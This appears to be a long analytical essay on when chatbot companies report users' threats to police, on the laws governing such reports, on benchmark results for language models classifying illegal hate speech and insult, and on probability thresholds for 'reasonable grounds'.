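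In that Rhode Island text, the response to possible violence is a notice referring the user to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline. The notice may help a desperate person who is thinking of hurting someone, but it doesn't warn the potential victim.

### When companies go to the police

American federal law lets a company warn the police in an emergency but doesn't oblige it to. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers of communication and storage services from disclosing the contents of users' messages. One exception, 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8), allows disclosure to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires it without delay. Whether a chatbot counts as such a service is open to argument.

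In 2001 Congress required the provider to "reasonably" believe in an "immediate" danger, but it dropped both words a year later. The provider's belief now has to be honest but not necessarily reasonable. The imminence requirement has nearly disappeared too, since a danger can require disclosure without delay even if the attack is weeks away. The Act also defines a governmental entity as an American one, so on its face the exception does not cover a report made directly to a foreign police force.

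Within this broad permission, companies set their own thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI's threshold was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. For privacy reasons, the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police. In June of that year its abuse detection flagged a British Columbia user's account for violent content, and the company banned the account. Staff considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided against it because, OpenAI said, they found no credible or imminent planning. In February 2026 the same person carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

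The attack came about eight months after the ban, so "not imminent" may well have been correct in June. That is a serious objection to the test, because a threat can become imminent later, when the company is no longer watching. Banning the account ended OpenAI's view of it, and the shooter opened another, which the company linked to her only after the attack.

OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the June account under the new ones. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of violence in the chat for the company to refer the case, so specificity, capability and imminence are in effect no longer necessary conditions. This seems right, since a person who plans an attack has no particular reason to tell a chatbot the date. But we can learn little from this case about how many false alarms the change will produce.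 To estimate that, we would need to know how many owners of similar accounts that OpenAI banned in 2025 never hurt anybody.

Anthropic's referrals in autumn 2026 show the opposite risk. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told the company's chatbot, Claude, that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Monitoring software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the police. After the alleged threat, she also mentioned getting a new gun, according to *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (Slashdot, 2026). Deputies arrested her at home on a charge of making a written threat, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026).

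A target and a newly acquired weapon are strong evidence of specificity and capability. Sincerity is harder to assess. The woman said she had used Claude like a diary, and people are more honest in diaries than elsewhere but also write things there that they would never do. Referring the case was probably right if the reported facts are correct, since the police could find out what Anthropic could not. The criminal charge is more doubtful. Florida's offence covers a threat sent in a way that allows another person to view it, and under *Counterman* the state has to show that she consciously disregarded the risk that someone would take her words as a threat, which will be difficult if she thought nobody was reading.

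Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two voluntary referrals by Anthropic within six weeks, one over an alleged threat to its chief executive in San Francisco, and notes that the company has published no threshold for either. Users therefore can't tell in advance which statements will lead to a police visit. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic applied the same test to the alleged threat to its chief executive as to the threat to the sheriff's office.

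On 3 December 2026 a group called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies asking for stronger safeguards. In letters with 21 signatures, the prosecutors asked for human review of high-risk conversations about firearms and for referral of serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police to users who indicate a plan to harm others.

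They also proposed that when a user shows an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot should enter a crisis protocol that the user cannot end by calling the conversation role play. In the example of the novelist's draft, this would stop a stalker from avoiding the protocol by pretending to be a writer. It would also stop a real novelist from correcting the chatbot's mistake, so the proposal makes sense only if a human reviewer can end the protocol quickly.

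### Whether any law requires a report

No law in Canada or, apparently, in any American state requires a chatbot company to tell the police about a user who seems likely to attack someone. The duties that Tobey and colleagues found in the twelve state laws all concern only the company's dealings with its own users. Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* explains that nothing in that state's act requires an operator to disclose confidential information. Parental notice under Adam's Law comes closest to a reporting duty, but it covers only danger to the child, and the operator can choose the helpline instead.

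Canada is considering a partial answer in Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, a post in arcanistzed's personal newsletter, describes the shooting as a major influence on the bill. In the text published by the Parliament of Canada, section 51 covers a user who "expresses" suicidal thoughts, or who means to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. The chatbot would have to interrupt the interaction immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human being. Like SB 243, the section does not require a threat to be credible or imminent. On a literal reading, the leftovers message would trigger the interruption because it states an intention to kill.

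The law firm Osler's summary, *Bill C-34 at a glance*, finds no general duty to search proactively for harmful content. But complying with section 51 would require some way of recognising what the user has expressed. Section 52 lets the government prescribe further measures for the same situations by regulation, and these might conceivably include reports to the police.

The bill requires operators only to disclose their practices on police referrals. In a digital safety plan, an operator would describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the police of content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. It would also report how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances, though the public version must omit the circumstances. The "reasonable grounds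 to suspect" threshold is far lower than the one OpenAI applied in 2025, because suspicion is weaker than belief, the suspicion need only be of a risk, and the violence need not be imminent.

The bill was still in committee on 5 December 2026, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The draft would have let the public and the new regulator compare companies' criteria before the next such case, and Anthropic would have had to write down its threshold, if it has one. A company with no criteria could comply by reporting that it has none.

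## How well models apply a legal definition

Published criteria would show what a company wants its software to catch, but not how often it succeeds. Researchers have measured this for a few offences, mostly the German ones on hatred and insult. They give a model a post and a legal definition, then compare its answer with a person's label. Models given only a section number tend to flag far too many lawful posts. Splitting the offence into separate questions removes many of these false alarms, but makes some models miss most of the illegal posts.

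### Breaking an offence into questions

Frederike Zufall and two colleagues turned the legal practice of checking an offence element by element into a method for labelling data. In 2019 they reduced the German offences of insult and defamation to six yes-or-no questions, which Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, set out:

1. Does the post target a living person or a specific group?
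2. Is it disparaging?
3. Is it a value judgment, as opposed to a factual claim?
4. Is it an abusive insult, meaning a taboo-breaking statement intended only to defame?
5. Does it contribute to a topic of public interest?
6. Is it abusive criticism, which goes beyond plausible criticism mainly in order to offend?

A fixed procedure turns the answers into a verdict. A post that targets nobody, or that isn't disparaging, is not punishable. An abusive insult is punishable, abusive criticism usually is, and a contribution to public debate usually isn't. If the answers conflict, a judge would have to weigh the circumstances, so the procedure leaves the case open. It also gives no verdict on factual claims, such as the one about the shopkeeper and the stolen goods. The six questions cover insult well but barely cover defamation.

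Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, applied the same method to the EU's 2008 framework decision. At its core, the decision covers posts that refer to a protected group or a member of one and incite hatred or violence against them. "Still too few synagogues on fire" meets both conditions, so it is punishable. A post calling for left-wingers to be shot incites violence, but it isn't punishable under the decision because political opinion isn't on the EU's list of protected characteristics.

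To test the method, researchers asked German public prosecutors to judge 156 hateful posts under section 130. Volunteers had invented the posts, because the prosecutors would have had to investigate any real one that was punishable. The prosecutors agreed closely with one another, while laypeople who had only the text of the section agreed very little. Laypeople who worked through the method's questions agreed more, both with one another and with the prosecutors.

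The full corpus has 1,000 German posts. Two laypeople answered the questions for each post, and a legal expert resolved their disagreements before the team trained any models. Only about 40 posts were punishable. Of the 425 tweets that an earlier project had classed as abusive or insulting, 0.9%, or about four, were punishable. A perfect abuse detector used to identify punishable posts would therefore have wrongly flagged about 421 of them.

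BERT, a language model from 2018, found only 28% of the punishable posts after training on these labels, with a precision of 69%. Separate models for the group and the conduct found 43% of the posts, but precision fell to 41%. They recognised incitement to violence fairly well but mostly failed on incitement to hatred, for which the corpus had only 14 examples.

Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023), in *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, used large language models and had legal experts label posts against eleven definitions. According to *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), some of these came from Canada's criminal code and human rights law, and others from platforms' conduct policies. The models scored well, though their explanations lacked coherent reasoning. But a post counted as a violation if it met any one definition,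 so a good score doesn't establish that a model can apply the criminal code, since a post may have broken only a platform's policy.

### Recent results under German law

Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, gave Zufall's corpus to six language models and asked which posts were punishable under section 130(1). He put the question in three ways:

- Bare question: the prompt names the offence and asks for yes or no.
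- Full legal prompt: the prompt contains the statute, a definition of every element and the way they combine, and tells the model to reason through them in order.
- Separate questions: the model answers yes or no on each element, with short legal notes on that element, and an ordinary program combines the answers.

The third method is Rulemapping. Von Cossel also works for the Berlin company behind it. A legal researcher who did not specialize in section 130 needed seven or eight hours to write and refine the questions. The table gives precision and recall on the 868 posts whose two lay labels agreed.

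| Model | Bare question | Full legal prompt | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% / 89% | 49% / 69% | 86% / 89% |
| GPT-4o | 37% / 91% | 34% / 99% | 83% / 84% |
| GPT-o1 | 34% / 100% | 36% / 100% | 80% / 82% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28% / 100% | 37% / 93% | 48% / 91% |
| OSS 120B | 34% / 95% | 37% / 94% | 75% / 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33% / 97% | 29% / 100% | 73% / 14% |

When given only the bare question, the models found nearly all the illegal posts, but about two of every three posts they flagged were lawful. The full legal prompt barely helped, except that Mistral Large became more selective and lost a fifth of the illegal posts. Asking separate questions more than doubled the precision of the first three models, with little or moderate loss of recall.

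The gain comes from how the program combines the answers. It labels a post illegal only if every required element is present, so a model can't let a post's general nastiness make up for a missing element. This rule also explains the failures, because missing any one element means missing the illegal post. A model that recognises each of three elements 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, will find only 73% of the illegal posts. GPT-5 mini must have recognised at least one element far less often than that.

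There are two reasons to discount the best figures. The reference labels come from a formula that combines answers to separate questions, which favours a method that works the same way. The labels may also count too many posts as illegal. Von Cossel's accuracy figures imply that about 80 of the 868 posts were labelled illegal, twice as many as Zufall and colleagues counted in the whole corpus after the legal expert's corrections. If the lower count is right, a model that reproduced his labels perfectly would have a precision of at most 50%.

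Von Cossel also scored the models on 102 posts that a legal expert had labelled. On these posts, precision with separate questions was 62% for GPT-4o, down from 83%, and 53% for Mistral Large, down from 86%. Only nine of the posts were illegal, so a few more cases could change these figures a lot. Separate questions still did better than the full legal prompt, with GPT-4o raising 5 false alarms instead of 22.

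Live traffic contains a much smaller share of illegal posts than this corpus. If one post in a thousand were illegal, even Mistral Large's best result would give a precision of only about 6%.

Gnadt and colleagues tested newer models on insult and defamation with 3,263 tweets from GermEval, a German competition. Annotators had labelled the tweets using the six questions, and about 13% counted as criminally relevant.

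The main score in these experiments is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for illegal tweets and the F1 for lawful ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, but a program that flagged nothing would still score about 0.47 here, because it would classify every lawful tweet correctly.

- Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 26 billion parameters, scored 0.73 with all six questions in one prompt and eight labelled examples. It found 74% of the criminal tweets, but 55% of the tweets it flagged were lawful.
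- GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest, scored 0.44 when the prompt gave only the numbers and titles of the sections. That is worse than flagging nothing. With the six questions asked separately, plus examples, it reached 0.72.
- A much smaller Gemma model, after training on the labelled tweets, scored 0.74. Its precision was 70%, but it found only 43% of the criminal tweets.
- A crude program that finds the labelled tweet with the most similar wording and copies its label scored 0.64. It beat most configurations of the smaller models, though it found only 36% of the criminal tweets.

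The crude program's success suggests that the tweets closely resemble one another, so a new topic could hurt any system that relies on the examples. However, the team had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and GPT-5.5 might do better with it. The team recommends using such models to sort posts for human review.

At least for insult, these results weaken the argument that capable models make it reasonable to require the removal of all illegal content, not just evident cases. A company that removed every tweet Gemma 4 flagged would delete more lawful tweets than criminal ones and leave a quarter of the criminal ones up.

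Most of this research is about hatred and insult, so less is known about how well models classify threats. *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) puts threats to commit serious crimes in the same class as incitement and the approval of crimes. Its other classes are banned symbols, insult and lawful comments. Prosecutors labelled 351 comments, and trained students and staff labelled another 839. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, classified 83% of the comments correctly when its prompt included ten similar labelled comments. There is no separate figure for threats.

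### Whether the model applies the text it receives

If a model applied the definition in its prompt, a fuller definition should generally improve its answers, but the evidence is contradictory. When Kums and colleagues added class descriptions to the same ten examples, accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Florian Ludwig and colleagues found in 2025 that models did better on section 130 with abstract information, such as the title of the offence, than with more concrete legal detail. Gnadt and colleagues found the opposite for insult. The average macro-F1 of their four open models rose from 0.53 with section titles to 0.59 with separate questions, although their best model did slightly better with the questions in a single prompt.

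The experiment by Korre and colleagues is closer to a direct test because it kept the posts the same and changed the law. They took 100 English tweets that an earlier project had classed as hateful towards immigrants or women. Three experts judged each tweet under Greek, Italian and British law. A tweet's score, from 0 to 3, was the number of experts who considered it prosecutable. Two models, Qwen2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (70 billion), had to predict that score.

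Without examples, adding the text of the law reduced the average error in three of the six combinations of model and country and increased it in the other three. All the errors were above 1 point, whereas always answering "not prosecutable" would have given an error of only 0.76 for Greece and Italy and 0.68 for the UK. Labelled examples helped, especially for Qwen2, but the researchers concluded that the models often failed to use the legal information and relied on what they had learned in training.

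Non-legal definitions have equally uneven effects. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 existing definitions of hate speech into 14 components, such as the target, the possible consequences and implicit hate. They recombined these into new definitions with otherwise identical wording and tested them with three small models on three datasets. More detail sometimes reduced missed posts and sometimes reduced false alarms, depending on the model and the data. An operator therefore can't assume that a refinement that works on one model will work on its replacement.

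There is more direct evidence that a model's prior concept of a category affects how it applies a legal definition. Von Cossel asked only about section 130(1), which doesn't contain the separate offence of Holocaust denial. Most of the models he prompted without separate questions flagged denial anyway, in some cases when a post merely mentioned it. He calls this "scope drift" and attributes it to training data in which offensive posts far outnumber illegal ones. In one German dataset, labels for toxicity outnumber labels for illegality by about nine to one.

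Models make similar mistakes with platform-style rules. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) includes a criterion under which bad language is unsafe only if it is explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. At least one model still flagged the paper's example of a man complaining that he had paid to see a bad film, though the text contained only one mild swear word. Under another criterion, models failed to flag a text that the criterion covered, apparently because it lacked the usual wording of a threat.

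A model's prior idea of hate speech is also likely to be a mixture of definitions. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares several. OpenAI's list of protected characteristics includes caste. The safety benchmark AILuminate accepts responses that demean people for their profession, politics or criminal record. The paper's own definition adds socioeconomic class, so a post that sneers at poor people is hate speech under that definition but probably not under the other two.

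Most posts get the same result under different legal definitions, so they can't be used to tell which definition a model is applying. Posts that are illegal under one law but not another are more informative. For example, a call to attack refugees can be incitement under section 130 but falls outside the EU minimum, which protects a narrower list of groups. A model that answers "punishable" under both texts is probably ignoring the list. Korre's experts found that most of the tweets about women fell outside the Italian law, which doesn't mention gender, so a model that applies the text should change its answer on those tweets when the prompt changes from British to Italian law.

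OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard for this problem by further training its open gpt-oss models to follow whatever policy the prompt contains. Von Cossel tested the larger of the original models, listed as OSS 120B in the table above. Adding the full legal text raised its precision from 34% to 37%, which leaves plenty of room for the extra training to help.

Even a model that followed a statute's text perfectly could misapply it, because much of the law is outside the statute. The EU decision doesn't define incitement to hatred and leaves the interpretation to national courts. Zufall and colleagues had to take their definition from German judgments, which require the speaker to go beyond mere rejection or contempt. A model given only the statute has to rely on what it already knows, which may include those judgments. That could be why bare titles did well in Ludwig's experiment, because a short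 summary may contain less law than the model has already learned. A company using a policy-following model would have to put the case law into the policy.

### When the labellers disagree

All these scores compare models with people, and the people often disagree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, as with the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

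Suppose two lawyers each consider 10 of 100 posts illegal, but only 5 are the same posts. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither chose, so observed agreement is 90%. Chance agreement is 82%, because two people who each picked 10 posts at random would agree on 82 posts on average, mostly ones that neither picked. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

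| Who labelled | What they decided | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two laypeople and a lawyer (Zufall and colleagues) | Whether the post targets a relevant group | 0.52 to 0.70 |
| The same | Whether it incites violence | 0.56 to 0.74 |
| The same | Whether it incites hatred | 0.00 to 0.39 |
| The same | Whether it is punishable under EU law | 0.33 to 0.43 |
| Three experts (Korre and colleagues) | Whether it is prosecutable in Greece | 0.12 to 0.25 |
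| The same | In Italy | 0.31 to 0.59 |
| The same | In the UK | 0.30 to 0.61 |
| Two groups of trained annotators (Kums and colleagues) | Which class of offence applies | 0.61 and 0.81 |

Agreement is higher on what a post describes than on its legal effect, and incitement to hatred is the hardest element. Kums and colleagues' two values fit this pattern and use a version of kappa for more than two people. The group with the higher value labelled many banned Nazi symbols and slogans, which are usually easy to recognise, while the other labelled mostly incitement and insults.

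The three experts in the study by Korre and colleagues were a doctoral student in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a graduate in European law. They disagreed about "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two didn't think the call for deportation necessarily had a racial motive. The third considered the date, the political climate and the reference to the US–Mexico border, and judged the text prosecutable. They differed over how much context to use, which an operator must also decide when choosing what to include in a model's input.

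By contrast, the six prosecutors who worked with Kums and colleagues were unanimous. They all came from the same cybercrime office and handle such comments every day, so they share a way of applying the statute. That makes their labels consistent, but a court might still disagree with them.

Labels from people without legal training are much less reliable. Kums and colleagues started with 765 comments that earlier projects or their own searches had marked as probably illegal, plus 300 hateful but lawful comments and 125 that a language model had written. In the end, 648 comments counted as lawful. The last two groups could account for at most 425 of these, so at least 223 (29%) of the 765 comments marked as probably illegal were lawful.

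Disagreement between qualified people limits what can be concluded from any score. If the first lawyer's labels in the two-lawyer example are treated as correct and the second lawyer is scored like a model, the second lawyer has 50% precision, 50% recall and a macro-F1 of 0.72. Gemma 4 scored almost exactly the same on insult, at a similar base rate. A score of 0.73 could therefore mean that the model is about as good as a second lawyer, or that it makes many mistakes no lawyer would make. Determining which is true requires knowing how well qualified people agree on the same posts.

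Some researchers remove disputed posts, which makes the labels cleaner and the test easier. Von Cossel's main results exclude 132 posts on which the laypeople disagreed, and Kums and colleagues dropped comments on which the students could not reach a consensus. A platform has to classify the difficult posts too, so its results are likely to be worse.

Korre and colleagues kept the experts' disagreements as part of the label, which is more useful for a law that covers only evident cases. Under British law, all three experts considered 8 of the 100 tweets prosecutable, and at least one expert considered 41 prosecutable. For Greece, the figures were 4 and 52. If illegality is evident only when competent people agree on it, a platform should remove 8 of these tweets under British law. A classifier trained on a single expert's labels could easily remove several times as many.

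### Errors by language and dialect

Most of the legal experiments use German posts, and models are often weaker on German law than on English-language questions. Von Cossel cites LEXam, a set of law exam questions on which models did systematically worse in German than in English. EuroLLM, which its developers designed to cover all the EU's official languages, still did worst of the open models in the experiments by Gnadt and colleagues, with a precision of 18% at its best setting. Korre and colleagues used English tweets and English translations of the Greek and Italian laws, so their results don't show how well a model would apply Greek law to a post in Greek.

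Slang makes it harder to answer the first legal question, whether a post refers to a protected group. In the corpus by Zufall and colleagues, the median group had 20 names and one had 135. Some of these names are ordinary words, such as "Goldstücke" (gold pieces) for people of colour or "Kartoffel" (potato) for ethnic Germans. BERT missed a version of a football chant about building a metro from Jerusalem to Auschwitz, which names no group and no violent act. Newer models probably recognise these expressions, but people who want to avoid detection keep inventing others.

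Dialect causes the opposite mistake, in which classifiers label harmless speech as abusive. Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as other tweets. The classifiers learned this bias from annotators, who had rated the dialect as more toxic. They were detecting offensive speech rather than crimes, but the bias can persist when a language model applies a legal definition if the model learned to recognize hate speech from similar data and relies more on that training than on the statute. The risk is particularly high for quoted slurs, because some communities also use such words among friends.

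When Sap and colleagues told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive. The same information might help a contextual model, but to supply it an operator would have to guess users' ethnicity from how they write, and European data protection law treats ethnic origin as sensitive data.

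## Reasonable grounds compared with a score threshold

An operator that knows how often its model is right still has to decide what to do about an individual user. Legally, that decision usually depends on the operator's reasons. Under section 192 of the Online Safety Act, for example, a company needs reasonable grounds to infer that a post is illegal. Software normally decides by comparing a score with a cut-off.

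A conclusion passes a reasonableness test if the reasons available in the case justify it. The reasons that count are not fixed in advance, and one new fact can outweigh all the others. If the sender of the rifle message adds that Ellis lent him the gun for the season, most of the grounds for suspecting him disappear. Whoever applies the test should also be able to state the reasons, so that the user can dispute them.

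A threshold sorts all cases by one number, which the operator chooses in advance. Two users who score 0.9 get the same treatment, even if one has quoted a violent song and the other has been stalking somebody for months. But the operator is consistent and can measure how often it is wrong, whereas two moderators who apply "reasonable grounds" may disagree for years without anybody noticing.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

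Decision theory offers a principled way to choose the number. Let p be the probability that a case is real, C_FN the cost of missing a real case (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). If the operator flags the case, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

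p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) traces the approach of setting a threshold by the relative harm of errors to a 1968 article by Kaplan on criminal trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. For threats, a miss is plausibly worse than a false alarm. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and the operator should act even on a case that has an 85% chance of being harmless.

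The answer depends on what "act" means, because a false alarm does more harm when the response is harsher. The harm values in this table are invented, and a missed threat always counts as 90 units.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Display a crisis hotline number | 1 | 1% |
| Have a moderator read the conversation | 10 | 10% |
| Report the user to the police | 90 | 50% |

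The threshold also depends on whose costs go into the formula. Under the Avia law, a French hate speech law that never took effect, a platform would have risked a €250,000 fine for each manifestly unlawful post it left up. If wrongly removing a post costs the platform €25 in lost business and complaint handling, and the fine is certain, its threshold for removal is 25/250,025, or about a 0.01% probability that the post is unlawful. A platform that cared only about money would remove a post that was 99.9% likely to be lawful. The Constitutional Council also objected that the law would encourage platforms to remove lawful posts.

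### Why a raw score will not do

In the formula, p is the real probability in live traffic. A classifier's raw score usually differs from p because calibration depends on the base rate.

Suppose an operator has worked out that its threshold should be 0.1. As in the earlier example of a score of 0.8, half the messages in its test set are threats, but only one in 1,000 in live traffic. Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

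real odds = likelihood ratio × odds before looking at the message

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often real threats get a given score than harmless messages do. On the balanced test set, the prior odds are even, so the odds implied by the score equal the likelihood ratio. In live traffic, the prior odds of a threat are 1 to 999, so a 10% probability that a message is a real threat requires a likelihood ratio of 111, which corresponds to a score of about 0.991. An operator who set the score threshold to 0.1 instead would flag a large number of harmless messages.

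This correction works only if the operator knows the base rate and the test messages resemble the live ones. Similarly, when a language model returns the words "90% confident", the operator can't use 90% as a probability in the formula until somebody has checked how often such answers are right.

### One flagged user in a million conversations

Suppose that a service handles a million conversations, of which 1,000 contain a real threat. That rate is invented, though it is of the same order as OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal planning among its weekly users. Classifiers A and B both find 90% of the threats but differ in their false positive rates:

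| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real threats flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8% | 47% |

I think a flag from classifier A, by itself, is clearly not a reasonable ground for treating a user as a threat. The flag is strong evidence in one sense, since it raises the probability that the user has made a threat from 0.1% to 8%, but about eleven of every twelve flagged users have threatened nobody. An operator who has only the flag has good reason to look further, but not to call the police.

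Classifier B is a harder case. A user it flags is slightly more likely to be harmless than not, but "reasonable grounds" doesn't obviously require more than an even chance. The 47% is also an average, so some flagged users may have a probability of 95% while others, who only just cleared the threshold, have a probability of 5%. The cost formula applies to each user's own probability, so an operator whose classifier has high overall precision can still be wrong to act against the users with the lowest probabilities.

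### The numbers judges give

Courts mostly refuse to say what probability a legal standard requires. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the US Supreme Court called probable cause, the standard for arrests and searches, "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". It also said the belief in guilt must be particular to the person.

Researchers have asked judges to express legal standards as percentages. McCauliff's *Burdens of Proof* (1982) reports a survey of federal judges, between 164 and 175 of whom gave figures for the standards below. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a 2007–2012 survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts.

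| Standard | Average, federal judges | Average, mostly state judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion (a brief stop by police) | 30% | 42% |
| Reasonable cause to believe | 41% | Not asked |
| Probable cause (an arrest or search) | 45% | 50% |
| Preponderance of the evidence (most civil cases) | 55% | 54% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt (criminal conviction) | 90% | 90% |

The averages don't show how widely judges disagreed about the lower standards. In the later survey, the standard deviation for reasonable suspicion was 22.5 points, so answers as far apart as 20% and 65% were not unusual. The judges in that survey also rated probable cause almost as high as the civil standard, although it is legally lower. In McCauliff's survey, judges rated reasonable cause about four points below probable cause, although the Supreme Court treats them as the same standard.

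"Reasonable cause to believe" is the closest of these to the British "reasonable grounds to infer", though the judges surveyed were in another country and were asked about searches and arrests. No more than three of McCauliff's 166 judges put the standard as low as 10%, so a flag from classifier A would satisfy almost none of them. They would presumably split over a flag from classifier B, with the roughly 96 who put the standard at 40% or lower accepting it and the roughly 70 who put it at 50% or higher rejecting it.

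Boggs, an American appeals judge, set an unusually low threshold for probable cause, "more than a 5 or 10 percent chance". The privacy blog TeachPrivacy objected that the police would then almost never fail the test unless they were searching at random. Classifier A's 8% falls between Boggs's two figures.

The cost formula can also show what costs a threshold implies. A standard of 41% makes sense if a missed case is about 1.4 times as bad as a mistaken accusation. An operator that uses 10% because it considers a missed threat nine times as bad therefore has very different values from the average judge in the survey. A 10% threshold is defensible for deciding to review a conversation, but much less so for deciding to report somebody.

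Courts occasionally rely on numbers to decide cases. In *In re As.H.* (2004), the only evidence against a juvenile accused of robbery was a witness who rated her certainty as "seven or eight" out of ten. The District of Columbia's appeals court reversed the finding of guilt, partly because an earlier survey had found that judges wanted more than 70% or 80% certainty. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt a search for "fool's gold".

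Legal scholars disagree about whether to define probable cause as a numerical probability. Kerr opposes a number because the police's written account usually leaves out relevant facts, and a loose standard such as "fair probability" lets a judge intuitively take those omissions into account. Goldberg proposes a number because the police increasingly rely on drug-sniffing dogs, facial recognition and DNA matching, which have measurable error rates, and a vague standard gives judges no way to decide which error rates are too high.

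A classifier's flag has a measurable error rate, but it leaves out facts. Requiring a minimum precision makes sense, because a flag with 8% precision shouldn't count as reasonable grounds by itself, even if the phrase is otherwise vague. When a flag meets that minimum, someone still has to consider the facts it leaves out.

### The gatecrasher

Many philosophers think that even a high probability is not enough. Their standard example, from L. Jonathan Cohen, is a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can identify anyone who paid. They sue a spectator picked at random. Nearly everyone feels that he shouldn't lose, even though the probability that he didn't pay is 50.1% and a civil claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. If he does lose, the organisers can win the same case against all 1,000 spectators, including the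 499 who paid.

Raising the threshold doesn't help much. In another version, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard and one takes no part. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, well above the 90% that judges give as the threshold for criminal proof, but convicting him on that figure alone seems wrong. Courts have faced real cases like this, such as *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which a woman could show little more than that the defendant's buses were the most likely to have caused her accident. The Massachusetts court held that mathematical chances were not enough.

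The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several explanations, and three of them bear on classifiers:

- The rodeo figures would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid, so they don't distinguish him from an honest one. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is 1.
- The evidence is suspiciously thin. A court may expect evidence that a conscientious investigation would have produced, and hold its absence against the accuser.
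- Verdicts like this give people no reason to behave. Anyone who pays for a seat is as likely to lose a lawsuit as anyone who climbs the fence.

Defenders of statistical proof reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. A court believes an eyewitness because similar witnesses are usually right, though psychologists have found that eyewitnesses are often wrong. They argue that if statistics produce fewer mistakes, preferring a confident witness is a bias that harms innocent people. Some American appeals courts have upheld convictions that rested almost entirely on a DNA match from a database search, which is a statistical argument about how rare a genetic profile is.

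Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that even mathematical methods that made trials more accurate would conflict too much with other values for general use. A defender of statistics has to explain why accuracy should outweigh those values, and the rodeo example suggests it doesn't always. The DNA cases are a weaker counterexample than they seem, because an innocent person would almost certainly not match. A match therefore distinguishes the defendant from most innocent people, which the rodeo figures can't do.

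### Whether a model's reading is evidence about the individual

A classifier's flag passes the likelihood test that the rodeo figures fail. Classifier A flags 90% of real threats and 1% of harmless conversations, a likelihood ratio of 90. The ratio for classifier B is 900. Most innocent users never trigger either classifier. The paradox arises in its pure form only if an operator acts without looking at what the user wrote, for example by suspending every member of a forum because 60% of them have posted threats.

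However, the average likelihood ratio can hide individual messages for which the evidence is useless. Suppose a trained classifier flags the rifle message because most of its training examples with a name, a date and a weapon were threats. A man returning a borrowed rifle would write the same sentence. The sentence's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1 for distinguishing an attack from an errand, which is the distinction that matters, and the sender is in much the same position as the spectator at the rodeo.

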